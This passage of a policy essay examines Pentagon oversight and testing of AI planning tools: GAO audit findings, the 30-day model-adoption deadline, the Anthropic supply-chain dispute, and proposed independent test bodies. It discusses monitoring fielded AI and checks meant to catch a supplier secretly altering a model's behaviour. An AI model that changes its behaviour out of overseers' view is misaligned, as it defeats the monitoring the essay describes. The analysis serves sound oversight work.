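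This office is also responsible for the Pentagon's binding manual on operational testing of AI, which leaves out generative AI. Its smaller staff must first do the work the law requires, so extending the manual to the language models that draft plans may have to wait.

The AI office has moved several times. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces it to a joint AI centre that the Pentagon set up in 2018 under its chief information officer. The CDAO replaced that centre in 2022 and reported directly to the deputy defence secretary. In August 2025, the Pentagon placed it under the head of research and engineering, a move the Research Service calls "an effective demotion". Supporters said the move would bring AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. John Shanahan, who led the original centre, said it signalled to the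 force that AI was not a priority.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the adoption of AI across the Pentagon and also oversees whether the Pentagon uses it responsibly. Having both jobs may matter more than the office's rank. It helps the CDAO spread good practice quickly, but also gives it a reason not to slow down its own projects.

In November 2024, before the move, the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) reported that the CDAO was overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. As a result, other parts of the Pentagon did not clearly know what the CDAO was responsible for.

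### What the Government Accountability Office found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The report reviews "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The programme's 2022 plan listed 64 lines of work. The CDAO provides guidance, and the armed services and agencies do most of the work.

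The CDAO's Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). By April, 29 of the 64 lines of work were still unfinished (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*). The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

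GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. The cases included agentic AI and automatic target recognition. EconoTimes gives these answers:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Did any requirements for the system match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after fielding? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |

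The four systems without matching requirements may have had other requirements, such as speed or accuracy, but testers can easily miss a safeguard that nobody wrote down as a requirement. The three "did not know" answers are also worrying, because an AI agent's behaviour can change after fielding even if its software does not.

Ten cases can't show how common these problems are, as GAO cautioned. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three answers of "did not know" would be consistent with a true share from 7% to 65%. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the new AI strategy, so it can't show what the strategy has changed.

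Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, and that the Air Force said its suppliers' models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics. Both problems matter for planning software because it often runs on classified networks and uses commercial models.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both by email. However, Bot Mutiny reports that CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff during the current reorganisation, so the agreement gives little indication of when anything will change. The Pentagon partly agreed to an earlier recommendation to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce, but GAO still listed it as open in September 2025 and had received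 no new information since a plan in August 2024.

### The policy of speed

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI first" force. Kane and Chaudhry describe its two most important provisions for testing: a Barrier Removal Board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law, and the Pentagon must adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release. Most of the Pentagon's detailed test procedures are its own policy, so the board could presumably waive them.

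In June, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 repeated the one-month deadline and called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also made assurance, which includes reliability and control, one of its four pillars. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum assigned no office or money to this work.

Hegseth's strategy for the Pentagon holds that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding AI that is imperfectly aligned with its users' aims. If a new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, staffs keep using the worse one while the new one is tested, and an adversary may not wait. Some faults also appear only in use, as happened with the eye-disease system in Thai clinics. The strategy also tells the Pentagon to measure how new AI affects missions, which could produce better evidence about human-AI teams than testing a model alone.

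Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed sooner, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the workforce, policies and test facilities that ordinary units need to use AI well, so adoption may stay confined to a few keen offices. The Pentagon also has not expanded its capacity to evaluate models to match the eight suppliers now cleared for its most classified networks. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but evaluators would need to test them to find out.

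If each of the eight suppliers released a model every four months, testers would have a new one to check about every 15 days. The trial described earlier, with 100 crews solving 20 problems each, would be nearly impossible to organise that often.

### When is it better to field first?

The two sides' disagreement depends partly on how soon people notice a fault. Suppose a targeting tool makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 30 are flawed. A new model would reduce the flawed ones to 20 if it works properly, but raise them to 100 if it has a serious hidden fault. A month of testing would reveal such a fault.

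Waiting a month for a sound model costs 300 extra flawed recommendations (10 a day for 30 days). Fielding a faulty one immediately adds 70 a day until someone notices and switches back. If q is the chance that the new model is faulty and d is the number of days before anyone notices, fielding first leads to fewer flawed recommendations on average when

(1 − q) × 300 > q × 70 × d

| Days before anyone notices the fault | Field first if the chance of a fault is below |
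|---|---|
| 3 | 59% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 30 | 12.5% |
| 180 | 2.3% |

The Pentagon's argument is therefore good for tools whose mistakes show up quickly, but much weaker for campaign planning, where a headquarters might need years to notice that the share of flawed plans had doubled. The calculation also gives every flaw equal weight, though a month's delay would be worth more if the hidden fault led to strikes on schools. A single 30-day deadline is the same for all these cases.

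The Pentagon could meet the 30-day deadline by having a few staffs run the new model alongside the old, approved one on the same problems, while commanders kept using the old model's plans. This would reveal some faults in realistic conditions, but it would take up officers' time and could not show how staffs behave once they depend on the new model.

### May a supplier limit how an army uses its model?

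The January strategy also requires an "any lawful use" clause in the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already used for classified work, would not accept the clause without exceptions.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Neither ban would stop a staff from using Claude to draft a course of action for a commander to approve. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a use, so the limits existed only in the contract.

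On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of its products. The company refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using those products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive systems.

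The Pentagon's argument is about who controls military operations. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said the company wanted a say in operational decisions, citing its offer to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called to ask. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. For example, a commander who plans a river crossing around a tool needs to know that it will be available during the crossing.

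Anthropic's argument about weapons mainly concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, not from doubts about the Pentagon's military expertise. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. The company accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the switch.

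The two courts that have ruled so far reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. It found no evidence that the company could access or alter a model already in use. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority thought Anthropic's motives were irrelevant, because the law defines a supply chain risk by what a company does, not why. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Judge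 Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked move to other models. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the technology chief of Palantir, which supplies Maven, said in October that the change was complete and had no operational impact. Palantir has an interest in saying so, and no public test results seem to compare how well staffs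 plan with the new models and with Claude.

The courts have not settled whether suppliers should set such limits. The California court said the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, so the litigation is mostly about how far the Pentagon may go in punishing a supplier that refuses its terms.

The dispute also affects what testers learn. A supplier often knows its model's failures better than anyone, so its warning that the model is not reliable enough for a task is evidence. If a company can lose its military business by insisting on a limit, other suppliers have less reason to give such warnings. But a supplier does not know the mission, and its values or commercial interests may influence where it sets the limit. A better arrangement might require suppliers to disclose known failures and leave the decision to the Pentagon, with a named official recording the reasons for overriding a warning.

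Independent tests would also address part of the Pentagon's worry about hidden changes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and cloud companies evaluated each new Claude model before approving it, by comparing its answers with answers from earlier models and from people. These checks would be the main chance to catch a supplier altering a model's behaviour in a new version, and the 30-day deadline leaves less time for them.

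### What Britain does differently

Britain gives responsibility for AI to senior officers within each defence organisation, so its oversight of planning software is not especially independent. For military aircraft, it better separates the people who approve a system from those who want to field it.

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Britain then created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently of the units that fly the aircraft and the teams that buy them.

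A similar authority for planning software could refuse approval when a programme office's evidence was poor. Its job would be harder than the aviation regulator's, because a language model changes more often than an aircraft and a bad plan is harder to recognise than a fuel leak. The Nimrod accident also shows that requiring an assurance case achieves little if everyone already assumes the system is safe.

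### Which reforms would help?

An independent test body for AI would not have to be large. Suppose it tested 24 new models a year, each with ten crews of five officers for a week. That would take 1,200 officer-weeks, or about 25 officers working full time, plus the staff to run the trials. Each trial could support only a modest claim, such as "fewer than one plan in ten fails," but the Pentagon has not published even that much for any planning system.

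Such a body would need protection from the officials whose projects it judged. One precedent is the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which used to report to the head of research and engineering. Senior officials said this reduced its influence, and Congress then required its director to report directly to the defence secretary. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could consider the same arrangement for the AI office. Reporting directly to the secretary would give testers more influence, but little independence from a secretary who wanted fast results.

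Incident reporting would be cheaper. In American civil aviation, pilots can report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. A planning staff could likewise report that its software had scheduled fuel for the wrong day, even if someone caught the error in time. Other staffs using the same software could then check their own plans. But people can report only the errors they notice, and a rise in reports could come from worse software or from more honest staffs. Planted errors would still be needed to estimate how many real ones get through.

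Congress could also make funding depend on evidence by paying for a small trial first and releasing the rest of the money after an independent report. A vendor that advertises 36% faster planning would then have to hand over the study behind the figure before winning a larger contract. A programme office might choose an easy test to get its money. To prevent this, the independent body would have to choose the test and set the pass mark before the trial began. Congress would also need to require the test by law, because otherwise the Barrier Removal Board could waive it.
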